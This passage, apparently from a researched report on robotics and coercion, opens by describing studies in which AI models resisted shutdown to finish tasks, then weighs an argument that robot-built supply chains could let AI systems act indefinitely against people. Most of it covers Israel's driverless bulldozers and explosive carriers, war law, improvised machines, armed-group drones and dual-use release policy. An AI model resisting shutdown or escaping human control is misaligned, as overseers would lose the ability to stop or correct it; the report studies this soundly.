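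Clear instructions don't work for every model, however. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The instruction's wording and position both made a large difference. Models were less likely to follow it when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for robot makers, because standing instructions are the natural place for a safety rule.

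DeepMind's explanation is probably right for the model it examined, which is partly reassuring because better instructions are easier to provide than a new model. But a bulldozer that keeps going is about as dangerous to someone in its path whether it does so to preserve itself or to finish a trench.

### Would robots that build robots free AI systems from people?

So far, people have been able to end every failure of this kind, partly because they supply the robots, the computers and the electricity. Hod Lipson's remark in Science News Explores that robots cannot multiply out of control while people make their parts has a counterpart for AI systems in general. The argument runs as follows:

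1. AI systems depend on people to make and maintain their hardware.
2. This dependence restrains them, because a system that turned against people would soon lose its chips and its power supply.
3. Robots that build robots could eventually do the work instead.
4. An AI system in control of those robots could then act against people's wishes and keep going indefinitely.

The first premise is true today, but AI systems are coming to depend less on people to control robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers with no expertise in robotics split into two teams to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use the company's model, Claude, took about half as long as the other team. In that experiment, Claude acted on the physical world through people who wrote programs with its help. A year later, language models were moving robot arms directly. Manufacturing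 has changed much less, and AI systems still depend on people to run the factories that make their chips.

The second premise is shakier. Dependence on people restrains an AI system only if people notice that something is wrong and agree to stop supplying it. Chip makers sell to customers whose plans they don't know, so a system with money or a cooperative owner could keep receiving hardware for years. It could also do a great deal of harm before its existing hardware wore out. The threat of losing its chips works only on a system that takes such consequences into account. Some models have put a can of compressed air on a burner without mentioning that it might explode, and it isn't clear that they would consider the loss of their chips.

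The third premise requires far more than robots that assemble other robots. Under the Foresight Institute's distinction, a robot that assembles copies from bought motors and chips is like the factory that buys its blocks. To replace people, robots would also have to do the suppliers' work, as they do in Binder's model of a fully automated economy.

People might be able to stop such an economy, since they would see it coming, but they would also be the ones building it. Companies would automate one mine or factory after another because it was profitable. Machines' dependence on people could therefore end without anyone deciding to end it, and without an AI system having to seize anything.

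There is little evidence for the fourth premise, which concerns what AI systems would do with their independence. A system could be dangerous without hating people. In a well-known thought experiment, retold by Science News Explores, a very powerful robot told only to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips and the machines that make them. The shutdown experiments show a mild form of this, in which AI systems put finishing a task ahead of a person's attempt to stop it. But those experiments lasted minutes and took place in settings the researchers had arranged. Keeping an industrial economy running against people's wishes would take years of planning and the cooperation of machines in thousands of places.

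As a remedy, Lipson suggests showing robots many examples of ethical behaviour, much as people teach children. In the experiments, some models refused dangerous requests in text and then carried them out with robot arms, which suggests that the examples would have to include physical tasks. Sun and colleagues argue that what models learn about safety in text does not carry over to action. Alt finds no such gap in the three closed models, possibly because their developers' safety training covers more than conversation, so the problem may be fixable.

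The argument also leaves out the robots' owners. A government whose robots could build more robots would need far fewer workers and soldiers to control a population, and the robots would be doing exactly what the government wanted.

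## Armies' use of robotic bulldozers

An army can put fewer soldiers at risk without self-replicating robots by taking the driver out of a machine it already owns, as Israel has done with its armoured Caterpillar D9 bulldozers. The Israeli army calls the driverless version Panda, while Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the conversion kit, calls it the RobDozer (Lappin, *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*). It is probably the best-documented construction robot in any war, although most of the information comes from the army, the manufacturer or their critics.

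### What the conversion adds

The Panda kit adds sensors, a communications link and a computer that moves the steering and the blade, but otherwise leaves the bulldozer much as it was. The IAI product page lists 15 tons of armour and a protected cab, and Ergozi notes in *RoboDozer* that a soldier can still drive from there. The operator's tablet shows the route, any obstacles and live video. In March 2025 an operator at a military expo in Alabama drove one of these bulldozers around a test site near Tel Aviv, according to The Jakarta Post's *Israel's unmanned bulldozers breaking ground in Gaza war* (2025).

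It is less clear how much the machine does by itself. In an undated announcement, IAI promises "various degrees of autonomy" in driving and earthmoving, with software that detects and avoids obstacles. The head of the project told Ynet in 2026 that the computer can build an accurate earth barrier at two in the morning, in fog or under fire, when a human driver would struggle. But The Jakarta Post reported in April 2025 that people were still operating these vehicles and that autonomous versions might follow. The army may have left the autonomous functions unused, or IAI may have improved them since that report.

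The driving and earthmoving that IAI describes as autonomous are close to what commercial digging robots do. No public account describes a Panda choosing or demolishing a building without a person at the controls.

### From clearing roads to demolishing buildings

StrategyPage's *Israeli D9 Robdozer* dates the first remote-control conversions to 2009 and claims that the Israeli army set out to convert every D9. The second claim is doubtful, since soldiers were still driving D9s in Gaza in 2025. During the Gaza war, which began in October 2023, the army announced for the first time that it was using Panda robotic bulldozers in combat. Ynet reported at the time that their tasks included opening paths, removing obstacles, raising earth banks, digging firing positions for tanks and demolishing buildings.

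The robotic bulldozers' main job seems to have been clearing the way for troops. Army doctrine requires engineers to clear any new area first, and Israel Hayom's *Inside the IDF's robotic arsenal* (2024) reports that anti-tank missiles had struck several D9s, which normally carry an operator and a commander. Calcalist's *Robots of war* describes Pandas moving at the head of a force, absorbing most of the fire and digging up explosives buried under roads. In about August 2024 the defence ministry ordered more conversion kits for around 100 million shekels ($26 million). Nobody has published the number of kits, so the price of converting one bulldozer is unknown.

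The army extended the practice to Lebanon in autumn 2024, when it deployed what ThePrint's *As IDF unveils robotic combat task force* describes as a robotic task force for clearing paths, bridging gaps and dealing with explosives. In February 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced a separate robot corps. Fighting with the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah resumed in March. The New Arab reports that in November Zamir inspected a team of driverless D9s, armoured carriers, robot dogs and drones in the Lebanese border town of Khiam and ordered the army to expand such teams. It is unclear how many bulldozers are involved. The Israeli Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025) reports tens of thousands of autonomous systems in the war, but that includes drones and robots of every size.

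There is much less evidence that Pandas have demolished buildings. The Israeli news site ערוץ 7 reported on 22 November, in *מחסלים, הורסים ומטהרים* (2026), that the army's robots can destroy buildings from kilometres away, and that more and more of them were operating in Gaza, Lebanon and the West Bank. It didn't distinguish between types of machine. An army officer told Israel Hayom in 2024 that the Panda was best suited to large operations in open terrain, and that the army preferred smaller robots in dense urban areas.

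The most specific account comes from *‘Render it unusable’*, a 2025 +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with eleven Israeli soldiers. One of them, whom the magazine calls A., said troops had used remotely controlled D9s and smaller bulldozers to place explosives, and that a single blast could take down a whole street. In his account, the bulldozers delivered explosives rather than pushing buildings over. No one has published a count of the buildings that driverless bulldozers destroyed by either method.

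### Armoured carriers filled with explosives

There is much better evidence linking another unmanned vehicle, the M113, to demolition. It is an American troop carrier from the 1960s, and Israel had put thousands into storage because they protected soldiers poorly. During the war the army fitted some with remote controls, filled them with explosives and blew them up beside buildings. JNS's *IDF deploys robotic APCs ahead of Gaza City offensive* reports that the army had first used Pandas to clear booby traps, but found the damage to them too costly. It had about 5,000 old carriers to use instead.

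Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor's *With booby-trapped robots loaded with explosives, Israel escalates killing and destruction* dates the robots' first use to May 2024, in the Jabalia refugee camp. In July, The National's *Were Israeli vehicles wrecked in Gaza remote-controlled weapons* (2024) described two wrecked M113 armored personnel carriers, at least one of which seemed to have been used as a guided bomb. According to Calcalist, the army still had only a few remotely operated carriers that summer and used them mostly to deliver food and ammunition. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli sources were calling the explosive carriers a standard procedure by June 2025, and that officers said in September that their use had tripled.

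Both sides reported heavy use of the carriers in the weeks before the ceasefire of 10 October 2025. Israel National News, citing the army's radio station, reported that the army was using them dozens of times a day and had destroyed hundreds of buildings with them. Gaza's rescue service, the Civil Defence, counted hundreds of detonations between August and the ceasefire, up to 20 in a day. These figures measure slightly different things, but they are close enough, and the sources opposed enough, that the scale isn't seriously in doubt.

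It is much harder to show which buildings the carriers destroyed. The most careful attempt was a Reuters investigation, republished by Malay Mail (2026). Satellite images showed that about 650 buildings in and around two districts of Gaza City disappeared in the six weeks to 11 October, or roughly 16 a day. Military experts identified wreckage from at least two exploded carriers in the rubble. One explosion had thrown a vehicle's track, which weighs hundreds of kilograms, onto the roof of a multi-storey building. Apart from those two carriers and some filmed airstrikes, Reuters could not establish what had brought the buildings down.

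People in Gaza call the carriers "robots", though some were less sophisticated than the name suggests. Al Jazeera's *Israel’s exploding robots still terrorise Gaza neighbourhoods* (2025) reports that soldiers used bulldozers to drag the explosive-laden carriers into place. Several failed to explode, and residents who returned after the ceasefire didn't know where all the unexploded ones were or what to do if they found one.

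In Lebanon, the army planned to use explosive robots because mountains and dense vegetation hinder heavy engineering vehicles there. Vilches Arguello reported in April 2026, in *IDF Unveils AI-Powered Robotic Warfare System, Breakthrough Artillery Against Hezbollah*, that the robots would reach large structures that ground troops could not. The number of buildings they have since destroyed isn't public.

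### Demolition with soldiers in the cab

Most of the documented demolition has no proven connection to unmanned machines. Dezeen's *Israel using planned demolitions to flatten “large swathes” of buildings in Gaza* summarises a BBC investigation that found footage of demolitions with explosives, excavators and bulldozers at 40 sites after March 2025. In the town of Khuza'a, 1,200 buildings were levelled within weeks. The BBC also found dozens of advertisements for demolition contractors to work in Gaza, which suggests that the army still needed human drivers and was short of them.

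The soldiers who spoke to +972 Magazine mostly described ordinary bulldozers and hand-placed explosives. One said that four or five bulldozers in Rafah had demolished 60 houses a day, an average of at least 12 each. Another said his battalion had blown up 300 to 400 buildings in 90 days. Avraham Zarviv, a D9 operator who posted videos of his work, told an Israeli television channel that he had destroyed about 50 buildings a week in Jabalia.

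The same is true in Lebanon. Christou (2026), in *Israel/Lebanon*, reports that The Guardian verified images of the army demolishing villages with excavators from six manufacturers, but doesn't mention remote control. The robotic team that Zamir inspected at Khiam belongs to the 769th Brigade. In 2024 this brigade set a three-kilometre range for destruction, according to a reservist who spoke to +972 Magazine, and its commander told an Israeli news site that he destroyed wherever there was "even a whiff of terror". The brigade now has driverless D9s, but nobody has shown that it used them to raze villages.

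### The army's case and its critics

The army cites the danger to its troops as its justification. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, said in August 2025 that Hamas had put explosives in nearly every building in the evacuated areas, and that detonating the carriers set off those explosives. The army estimates that the carriers neutralised thousands of explosive devices. It told Reuters that it considered military necessity and the need to limit harm to civilians when choosing targets and weapons, and told +972 Magazine that it has no policy of destroying buildings as such.

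Hamas denies booby-trapping buildings and says it could not have done so on the scale Israel claims. The denial is hard to accept in full, because Hamas had good reason to set traps and, according to The Jerusalem Post, army footage has often shown secondary explosions after a strike. But stored munitions could also have caused those explosions, and the footage can't show how many of the demolished houses contained traps or munitions. The army did not reply when Reuters asked for evidence that Hamas had used particular buildings.

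Hesham Badawi, whose five-storey house in Gaza City was one of those Reuters investigated, said the army gave no warning before a carrier exploded there in September 2025. The blast left him and 41 relatives homeless. Reuters could not verify every detail or determine the army's target. Residents, Israeli security sources and Gaza's authorities agreed that people had usually but not always left after a warning. A man trapped near Jabalia in October 2024 told Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor that one explosion had destroyed six or seven houses, and that the army detonated the vehicles whether or not anyone was in the houses.

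The most damaging testimony comes from soldiers describing the reasons for demolition. Yotam, a deputy company commander, told +972 Magazine that his battalion commander had instructed him to find "something relevant" and demolish it. He said a division commander called the destruction a way to press Hamas to agree to a hostage deal. A reservist who trained for the invasion of Lebanon in 2024 said an officer told his battalion that its goal was to destroy Shiite villages and prevent the residents from returning. If these accounts are accurate, at least some of the demolition was meant to coerce.

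The army replied that the soldiers' claims lacked detail and did not match its policies or orders. The soldiers said they had seen no written orders from the general staff. The two accounts are compatible. An official military source told the magazine that field commanders have broad discretion to demolish buildings that could pose a threat, and a former senior security official said that the general staff had lost control of the destruction.

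Bulldozers also helped to block movement, according to Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor. It reported in October 2024 that the army had cut northern Gaza off from Gaza City with military vehicles, sand barriers and the rubble of destroyed homes. This is the closest real example of rubble being used to coerce people, and it was done without a stone-stacking robot. The report doesn't establish whether the bulldozers had drivers on board.

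### The test of military necessity

The law of war allows an army to demolish houses only when military necessity justifies it. The classic definition of necessity, quoted in the war-crimes database Case Matrix Network, covers measures that are both indispensable for winning and lawful, so an army can't use necessity to excuse something the law forbids in all circumstances.

The legal test for destroying property varies with the situation. Under Article 53 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power may destroy property only where military operations make it "absolutely necessary". The older Hague Regulations forbid destroying an enemy's property unless military necessity requires it. In an attack, an army must also aim at military targets and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A house is normally protected as civilian property, but it can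 lose that protection if fighters use it.

Unlawful destruction of property is not automatically a war crime. Under the International Criminal Court's treaty, war crimes include "extensive destruction" of protected property, carried out "unlawfully and wantonly" and not justified by military necessity, and deliberate attacks on civilian property. The Lieber Institute's *Rules Governing Property Destruction Outside of the Attack and Occupation Contexts* warns that prosecution may be difficult when the destruction happened neither in an attack nor under occupation. That might be the case when an advancing army bulldozes an empty village.

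Courts also consider what the commander knew at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully destroying civilian property in a scorched-earth retreat, because he could honestly have concluded that the situation required it. This gives commanders some, but not unlimited, room for error. Human Rights Watch argued in 2002 that necessity never justifies more violence than a particular operation strictly needs to succeed.

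Suppose an army finds a wired explosive in a house beside the only road its troops can take. If it can't defuse the device, destroying the house is probably lawful. Destroying the rest of the street because some of the houses might contain explosives is much harder to defend. Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN human rights office for the Palestinian territories, made this argument to Reuters about Gaza City. He said demolition without military necessity could amount to the war crime of wanton destruction.

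Buffer zones are a harder case still. One soldier told +972 Magazine that there had been "a logic" to levelling a village near Gaza's border, because it widened the cleared strip, but that his later demolitions near the coast had no military reason. A court might not accept the reason for levelling the village either. A ruling quoted by Case Matrix Network treats the preventive destruction of civilian settlements as a war crime, with only rare exceptions. Amnesty International's *Israel's systematic destruction of high-rise buildings must be investigated as war crimes* (2026) adds that demolition continued after the ceasefire in areas the army fully controlled and Palestinians could not enter. Booby traps could still endanger soldiers there, but an army that controls an area has more time to look for them.

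These rules apply whether or not the machine has a driver. Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor argues that the explosive carriers are illegal in themselves, because nobody can limit their effects to military targets. This is one of the weaker arguments against them, since a soldier can steer a carrier to a chosen building and wait for people to leave. A stronger argument is that such a large explosion in a crowded district will often do disproportionate damage. Two international law scholars, the UN human rights office and two military experts told Reuters that this use of the carriers may have broken the rules against hitting civilian property or using disproportionate force.

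Robots could even weaken the claim that destroying a house was necessary because searching it was too dangerous for soldiers. The army says that soldiers in Lebanon no longer enter buildings or tunnels until robot dogs and drones have inspected them. A robot may miss a hidden device, so the claim still has some force, but a court could reasonably ask why the army didn't send a robot in first.

### What changes without a driver

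Keeping people out of bulldozers must have saved lives, but neither the army nor IAI has published an estimate of how many the Panda has saved. Hamas killed and injured soldiers in D9s earlier in the war. Hezbollah has since become skilled with small attack drones, which caused most Israeli army deaths in Lebanon between April and mid-June 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch*. A Hezbollah drone also hit an army bulldozer that July.

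Lower risk also changes what commanders are willing to order. A security official told Calcalist that commanders would once have "thought ten times" before some tasks, for fear of losing soldiers, and can now send the machines. This is good evidence that removing the driver leads to more missions, but the official was talking about dangerous work in general, not about demolishing empty houses, which rarely puts a driver in much danger.

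All Israel News' *IDF using robotic forces to conduct combat engineering operations against Hezbollah* reports that robots let the army carry out more demolitions in southern Lebanon, where a ceasefire of uncertain length had left it short of time. Robots also help with a shortage of soldiers. But in Rafah, drivers of ordinary bulldozers were already demolishing a dozen houses a day each, so a Panda would probably add little speed where nobody is shooting. It is most useful where a crew could not work at all.

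An Israeli journalist who visited southern Gaza in April 2025 reported that armoured carriers turned into bombs had become a cheaper alternative to airstrikes. The army had almost no other use for these carriers because their armour was too weak to protect soldiers, which hardly matters when nobody rides inside. It advertised an unspecified number for sale in May 2025 but later cancelled the sale. A security source told Reuters that this allowed it to turn more of them into bombs.

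Supply restrictions seem to have encouraged the Israeli army to use more explosive carriers. The United States paused deliveries of the 2,000-pound Mark 84, Israel's largest airborne bomb, and in November 2024 it paused sales of D9 bulldozers because of concern about the demolition of homes. (D9 deliveries resumed under President Trump.) Israeli security sources told Reuters that shortages of both were part of the reason. The army already had the carriers in storage, and they did more damage to surrounding buildings than D9s did.

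The effect on accountability is harder to judge. A driver can refuse an order, but drivers have been a weak restraint in practice. The reservist who had trained to destroy villages in Lebanon refused to report for further duty and was not punished. But Zarviv was proud of his work, and another soldier described apathy among men on their fourth or fifth deployment. Even Yotam, who objected to his commander's instruction, still helped choose five buildings because he thought other soldiers would otherwise pick at random.

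Zarviv is known because he filmed himself. A remote operator, whom people on the ground never see, might leave no such evidence. However, a Panda sends live video to a screen, and if the army kept that video along with the operator's commands, investigators would have a better record of each demolition than a driver's memory. No public evidence indicates that the army keeps them for this purpose. The officer who chose the building remains responsible for that choice, whichever machine is used.

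### Similar machines elsewhere

Andrew Fox, a retired British army major, told The Jakarta Post that Israel was probably the first country to use remote-controlled combat machinery in an active war zone. But Russian engineers used a remote-controlled mine-clearing machine, the Uran-6, in Syria in 2016, and since 2013 the British army has had the Terrier, an armoured digger that soldiers can also drive by remote control. His claim is stronger if it refers to heavy bulldozers working in large numbers under fire.

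Ukraine has more experience than Israel with some kinds of ground robot, but uses them differently. Its deminers clear farmland with remote-controlled machines such as the Croatian MV-4 and the Swiss GCS-200, which churn the soil to set off or break up mines. Its soldiers use small tracked and wheeled robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and take explosives to Russian positions. All are far lighter than a D9, and none has a comparable record of flattening neighbourhoods.

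Other armies could acquire something like the Panda fairly easily, since a government that already has bulldozers would need to buy only the conversion kit. Ergozi reports interest from the United States and India. An IAI executive told ThePrint that the same technology works on any vehicle, and a senior Israeli defence industry official told Calcalist that engineers could convert any crewed vehicle to remote control as they did the D9.

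## Adaptation by private people and armed groups

Private people and armed groups can't order a conversion kit from a defence company, so they adapt machines they already own or can buy or steal. For example, a bar owner in Atlanta built a robot from a mobility scooter and a meat smoker.

### BumBot

Rufus Terrill built BumBot in 2007 to drive away people who gathered near his bar at night. CBS News' *"Bum Bot" Targets Atlanta Vagrants* reports that he spent three months collecting the parts. He mounted the robot on a scooter, made its head from a smoker, and spoke through a home-alarm loudspeaker. It weighed 300 pounds (136 kilograms) and had a spotlight, a video camera and a water cannon.

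Terrill operated BumBot by remote control, walking about three metres behind it. He was an engineer who had designed weapons systems for the military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot reports for security duty*, but building BumBot required far less expertise. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh points out in *When DIY Robots Invade* that almost anyone can now make a primitive robot in a weekend.

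Terrill usually sent the robot to the car park of a nearby child care centre, where he said people dealt drugs, and told them through its loudspeaker to leave or be sprayed. He was using a threat to control where people went, which is coercion on a small scale. CBS News describes an older man raising his hands and shuffling away while a group behind him scattered. Terrill said he had never fired the cannon at anyone, and neither news report mentions an injury.

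The law kept BumBot from becoming more dangerous. Terrill had wanted to arm it with a stun gun or paint gun, but the police told him that shooting someone could count as assault and that he would risk charges if he deliberately sprayed anybody. He drew up plans for a version that fired nets, then worried that he would be jailed for it. These warnings probably worked because the whole neighbourhood knew who owned the robot. The patrols continued but achieved little, because the men usually came back within a few hours.

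Before he built BumBot, Terrill patrolled with an assault rifle until the police told him to put it away. The robot let him go on frightening people. His bar sold T-shirts with a picture of it. Nourbakhsh thinks admiration for home inventors made people less concerned about what Terrill was doing. He also fears what he calls "robot smog", in which public places fill up with home-made machines that act out their owners' opinions.

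### The Granby bulldozer

Marvin Heemeyer's armoured bulldozer was far more destructive than BumBot and contained no robotics. Heemeyer ran a muffler repair shop in Granby, Colorado, and had lost a long dispute over a concrete plant next door. He bought a used Komatsu bulldozer at auction for $16,000 and spent 18 months armouring it in secret. On 4 June 2004 he drove it through the town for more than two hours and hit 13 buildings, including the town hall, the newspaper office and a former mayor's home.

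The main skill he needed was welding, and acquaintances said he was exceptionally good at it. He sat inside the armour and steered by video cameras. According to The Spokesman-Review's *20 years after a bulldozer rampage in a small Colorado town* (2024), an inspector once visited his shop and didn't notice the machine, which stood a few feet away under a tarpaulin.

Colorado Public Radio's *This Man Barely Escaped Killdozer's Path* puts the damage at $7 million or more. CBS News' *It's Been 15 Years Since The Granby Bulldozer Rampage* (2019) gives lower figures of $5 million and at least 12 buildings. In all accounts, Heemeyer was the only person who died.

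The evidence contradicts the claim by Heemeyer's admirers that he took care not to hurt anyone. The sheriff's department, cited by Snopes (2017), put the lack of casualties down to luck. People had been inside 11 of the 13 buildings until moments before he struck, and children were attending a programme at the library when the attack began. He also shot at a man who tried to stop him, at state troopers and at propane tanks. The bulldozer's low speed gave people time to get out.

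Police bullets had no effect on the machine, the owner of the concrete plant failed to block it with a front-end loader, and an undersheriff climbed on top but found no way in. The attack ended when part of the bulldozer fell through the floor of a hardware store, and Heemeyer then shot himself.

This was revenge rather than coercion, because Heemeyer demanded nothing. It could still intimidate officials elsewhere, since some far-right groups celebrate him every June. Anyone with enough money could also copy the machine. Sky-Hi News' *Killdozer rampage marks 22nd anniversary* (2026) shows a replica built by the YouTuber Cody Detwiler crushing a vehicle on his land in Tennessee.

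Remote control would have let Heemeyer attack without being inside the bulldozer, and perhaps without anyone knowing who was driving, though it would not have made the blade any more powerful. The police could have tried to jam the signal.

### Armed groups' drones and vehicles

Armed groups have used bulldozers too. In May 2015, Islamic State fighters attacking the Iraqi city of Ramadi used an armoured bulldozer to clear concrete barriers out of the way of truck bombs, and the city fell within days.

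Drones are much more common, because they are cheap, easy to smuggle and expendable. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* cites a 2025 count by the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, which found that 469 armed groups worldwide had used them.

JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa, quickly learned to attack with drones. In September 2023 it dropped two explosive devices on a rival militia in Mali, and neither went off. By mid-November 2026, ACLED had recorded 187 JNIM drone attacks, including one that killed five soldiers in Togo, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics*. Armed groups in the region apparently buy commercial drones through smuggling networks for a few hundred dollars each and modify them.

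After buying drones, an armed group still needs a lot of preparation to use them well. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, analysed 245 incidents and used Ukrainian training data to estimate the preparation behind them. They estimate that JNIM's first attack took roughly three months to prepare. The most ambitious attack came in March 2026, when 18 pilots from the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones against a base at Gao. They estimate that this attack took 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 per pilot, and about 180 practice drones. An air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage.

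These estimates come from another war and were adjusted for local conditions, so the exact hours are unreliable. But other evidence suggests that the separatists needed time and help. Their spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians had given members a 30-day course in 2023, and that the group first used attack drones in a major battle about ten months later. Reuters could not identify the trainers, and Ukraine denies supporting armed groups in the region.

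Defences have done little to stop these attacks. Counter-drone systems engaged the attackers in just ten of the 245 incidents, and jamming doesn't work on some newer drones. Lyammouri and Milnes think the groups' main constraint is their small stock of drones, with no drone industry or government sponsor to supply more. They also mention a shortage of operators, so skill probably still matters.

In Latin America, criminal groups use drones more plainly for coercion. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) summarises Håvard Haugstvedt's study of 44 incidents. Haugstvedt compares the Mexican cartels' methods to strategic bombing in miniature. In October 2025, for example, three drones carrying explosives hit a state prosecutor's office in Baja California and damaged vehicles, according to the Texas broadcaster KEDT (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the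 research centre NCITE attributed 221 drone incidents in Mexico between 2021 and 2025 to cartels and other criminal groups. Only 27 of those incidents were fatal, killing 77 people in total, but attacks that kill no one can still frighten residents and prosecutors.

The practice can also spread fast. In Colombia, ACLED counted one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted 333 in 2025. Most attacks hit soldiers, police and rival groups, but more now affect civilians.

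Fear of the consequences may restrain the cartels more than any technical defence. The US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC, 2025) knew of no cartel drone attack inside the United States, and expected the cartels to avoid anything that would draw the attention of American police. Cartels also depend on commercial markets, delivery networks and technical experts, according to a second Small Wars Journal article (2026), so supply may restrain them too.

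A group would need far fewer bulldozers than drones, and could probably steal one from a quarry. Keeping the bulldozer would be harder, because it is too slow to escape an aircraft.

### How open robotics lowers the barrier

Drones have been so easy to adapt partly because of free software. Righetti and Boulanin, a roboticist and an arms-control researcher, argue that openness in robotics worsens its existing dual-use risks. People can learn what works from published research, use open software instead of writing their own, and make or modify parts cheaply with open hardware designs and 3D printing.

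Righetti and Boulanin argue that developers who publish their work lose control over what others do with it. One of their examples is Betaflight, free flight-control software for multi-rotor drones, which Ukrainian manufacturers now use in drones that crash into their targets. Another is ROS, open robotics software that its developers intended for civilian use but that now has a military offshoot called ROS-M.

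Righetti and Boulanin argue that the likelihood of misuse depends partly on how mature the work is. A theoretical paper is less "misuse ready" than a tested software package because somebody still has to turn the theory into a working machine. The likelihood also depends on how much expertise a user needs, and poorly documented code can defeat even a skilled engineer. The field matters as well. They consider drone flight software riskier than an open-source surgical robot, which could also be used to hurt a patient, because people are more likely to misuse the drone software directly and a flying machine can do harm over a wider area.

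By this reasoning, HEAP's published stone-stacking method is a modest risk, because a reader would still need a suitable excavator, the right sensors and a capable team. The Gravis Robotics kit for excavators is much closer to being ready for misuse, but it is a commercial product, so the company can refuse to sell it to particular customers.

General-purpose AI models could reduce the need for expertise. Righetti and Boulanin warn that open models that work on many kinds of robot will take less engineering effort to misuse. Lyammouri told Dutch Caribbean News that armed groups in the Sahel already use offline AI tools, including an open model from the French company Mistral, to produce training material.

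The West African attacks support Righetti and Boulanin's view that any motivated person could build a mobile weapon, but only for crude weapons. The separatists needed years, and probably outside trainers, to mount an effective campaign.

In a shorter article for IEEE Spectrum, they also say that misuse of open robotics is probably more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research, which takes far more resources. That is plausible, but a biological weapon could kill vastly more people than a modified drone, so robotics may not need equally strict rules.

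They don't want robotics to become secretive. Openness lets researchers check each other's results, speeds up progress and allows people without the backing of rich institutions to take part. They say that closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response".

### Their four proposals

Biology already has some of the checks that Righetti and Boulanin want for robotics. bioRxiv and medRxiv, websites where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, screen those papers for dangerous material. Robotics has no equivalent, and most engineering students never learn about dual use.

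Education is the easiest place to start, because a single university could act without waiting for anyone else. They want universities to teach dual use and security inside core robotics courses, because students tend to see separate ethics classes as unrelated to engineering. Teachers would need training first.

Righetti and Boulanin also want researchers to assess risks before publishing. Funders could make an assessment a condition of a grant, professional societies could supply checklists, and journals could review the assessments along with the research. Mandatory rules would require an agreement that may be hard to reach, so the two suggest prizes for good risk assessments as an easier first step.

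Moderated release is the most contentious proposal. Reviewers would screen papers for serious dangers, and people who wanted high-risk code would have to prove their identity and state how they planned to use it, as customers of gene-synthesis companies already do. Researchers would sort projects into risk levels, with no restrictions on the lowest. A committee would record cases of misuse. Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that companies or governments could use such a system as an excuse to close off their research, and call for clear rules to prevent this.

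Finally, Righetti and Boulanin want roboticists to agree on red lines, meaning uses that nobody should support. Some robot makers have already pledged not to arm their general-purpose machines. Developers could write red lines into their licences, then sue anyone who broke them or cut off their updates. Agreement would be difficult, and Righetti and Boulanin concede that self-imposed rules may be too weak to hold violators to account.

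Moderated release is the only one of these proposals that would hinder a determined stranger, and only for code that isn't public yet. A licence may deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but a cartel would ignore it. None of the proposals would have affected Terrill or Heemeyer, whose machines didn't depend on published robotics research.

### Scoring an invented release

Righetti and Boulanin suggest a simple matrix for deciding how risky a release is. The assessor scores the likelihood of misuse, $L$, and the severity of the harm, $S$, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and multiplies them:

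$$R = L \times S$$

In their grid, a result of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. But in the caption under the grid, 3 is low and 6 is both medium and high.

Suppose a university laboratory wants to publish planning software like HEAP's for an excavator that builds walls from rubble. The obvious misuse would be to wall off a village. The likelihood seems low, because the user would need a specially equipped excavator, and a bulldozer could block the road sooner. The severity is perhaps medium. People could die if a wall cut a village off from its hospital, but the wall would go up slowly and another excavator could take it down. The score is 2, so the laboratory could publish with few precautions.

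Other reasonable assumptions give different answers:

| What the laboratory publishes | Worst harm considered | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Rating in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone planner only | A temporary blockade | 1 | 2 | 2 | Low |
| Stone planner only | A long siege | 1 | 3 | 3 | Medium |
| Tested package that also drives and digs | A temporary blockade | 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium |
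| Tested package that also drives and digs | A long siege | 2 | 3 | 6 | High |

The severity score is uncertain because the matrix doesn't specify whether to count all the harm a user might do or only the harm that the release makes possible. An army that besieges a village with this software could have done it with ordinary bulldozers. If the laboratory counts only the added harm, the severity may be 1 in every row, which would lower every score to 1 or 2. That seems the fairer way to judge the stone planner. It is less convincing for the digging package, which could let one person do work that used to require several willing drivers.

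The likelihood is even harder to judge because there is no known case of anyone misusing open excavator software. A low score may also rise over time. Few excavators today can be controlled by computer, but that is changing, and the laboratory can't withdraw the code once people have downloaded it. The record of real misuse that Righetti and Boulanin propose would eventually let assessors use evidence instead of guesswork.

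Righetti and Boulanin list several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, including releasing software in stages, limiting what it can do and giving it only to people who identify themselves. The laboratory could publish the stone planner with a simulator, which would let other researchers test the method, and share the software that moves a real excavator only with users it has checked.

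## Taking control of other people's machines

Checking who downloads software doesn't stop someone from taking over a machine that already runs it. A hijacker also doesn't have to buy an excavator or find somewhere to hide it. Security researchers have taken over cranes, humanoid robots and robot dogs, mostly machines they owned or had permission to use.

### From a command to a moving machine

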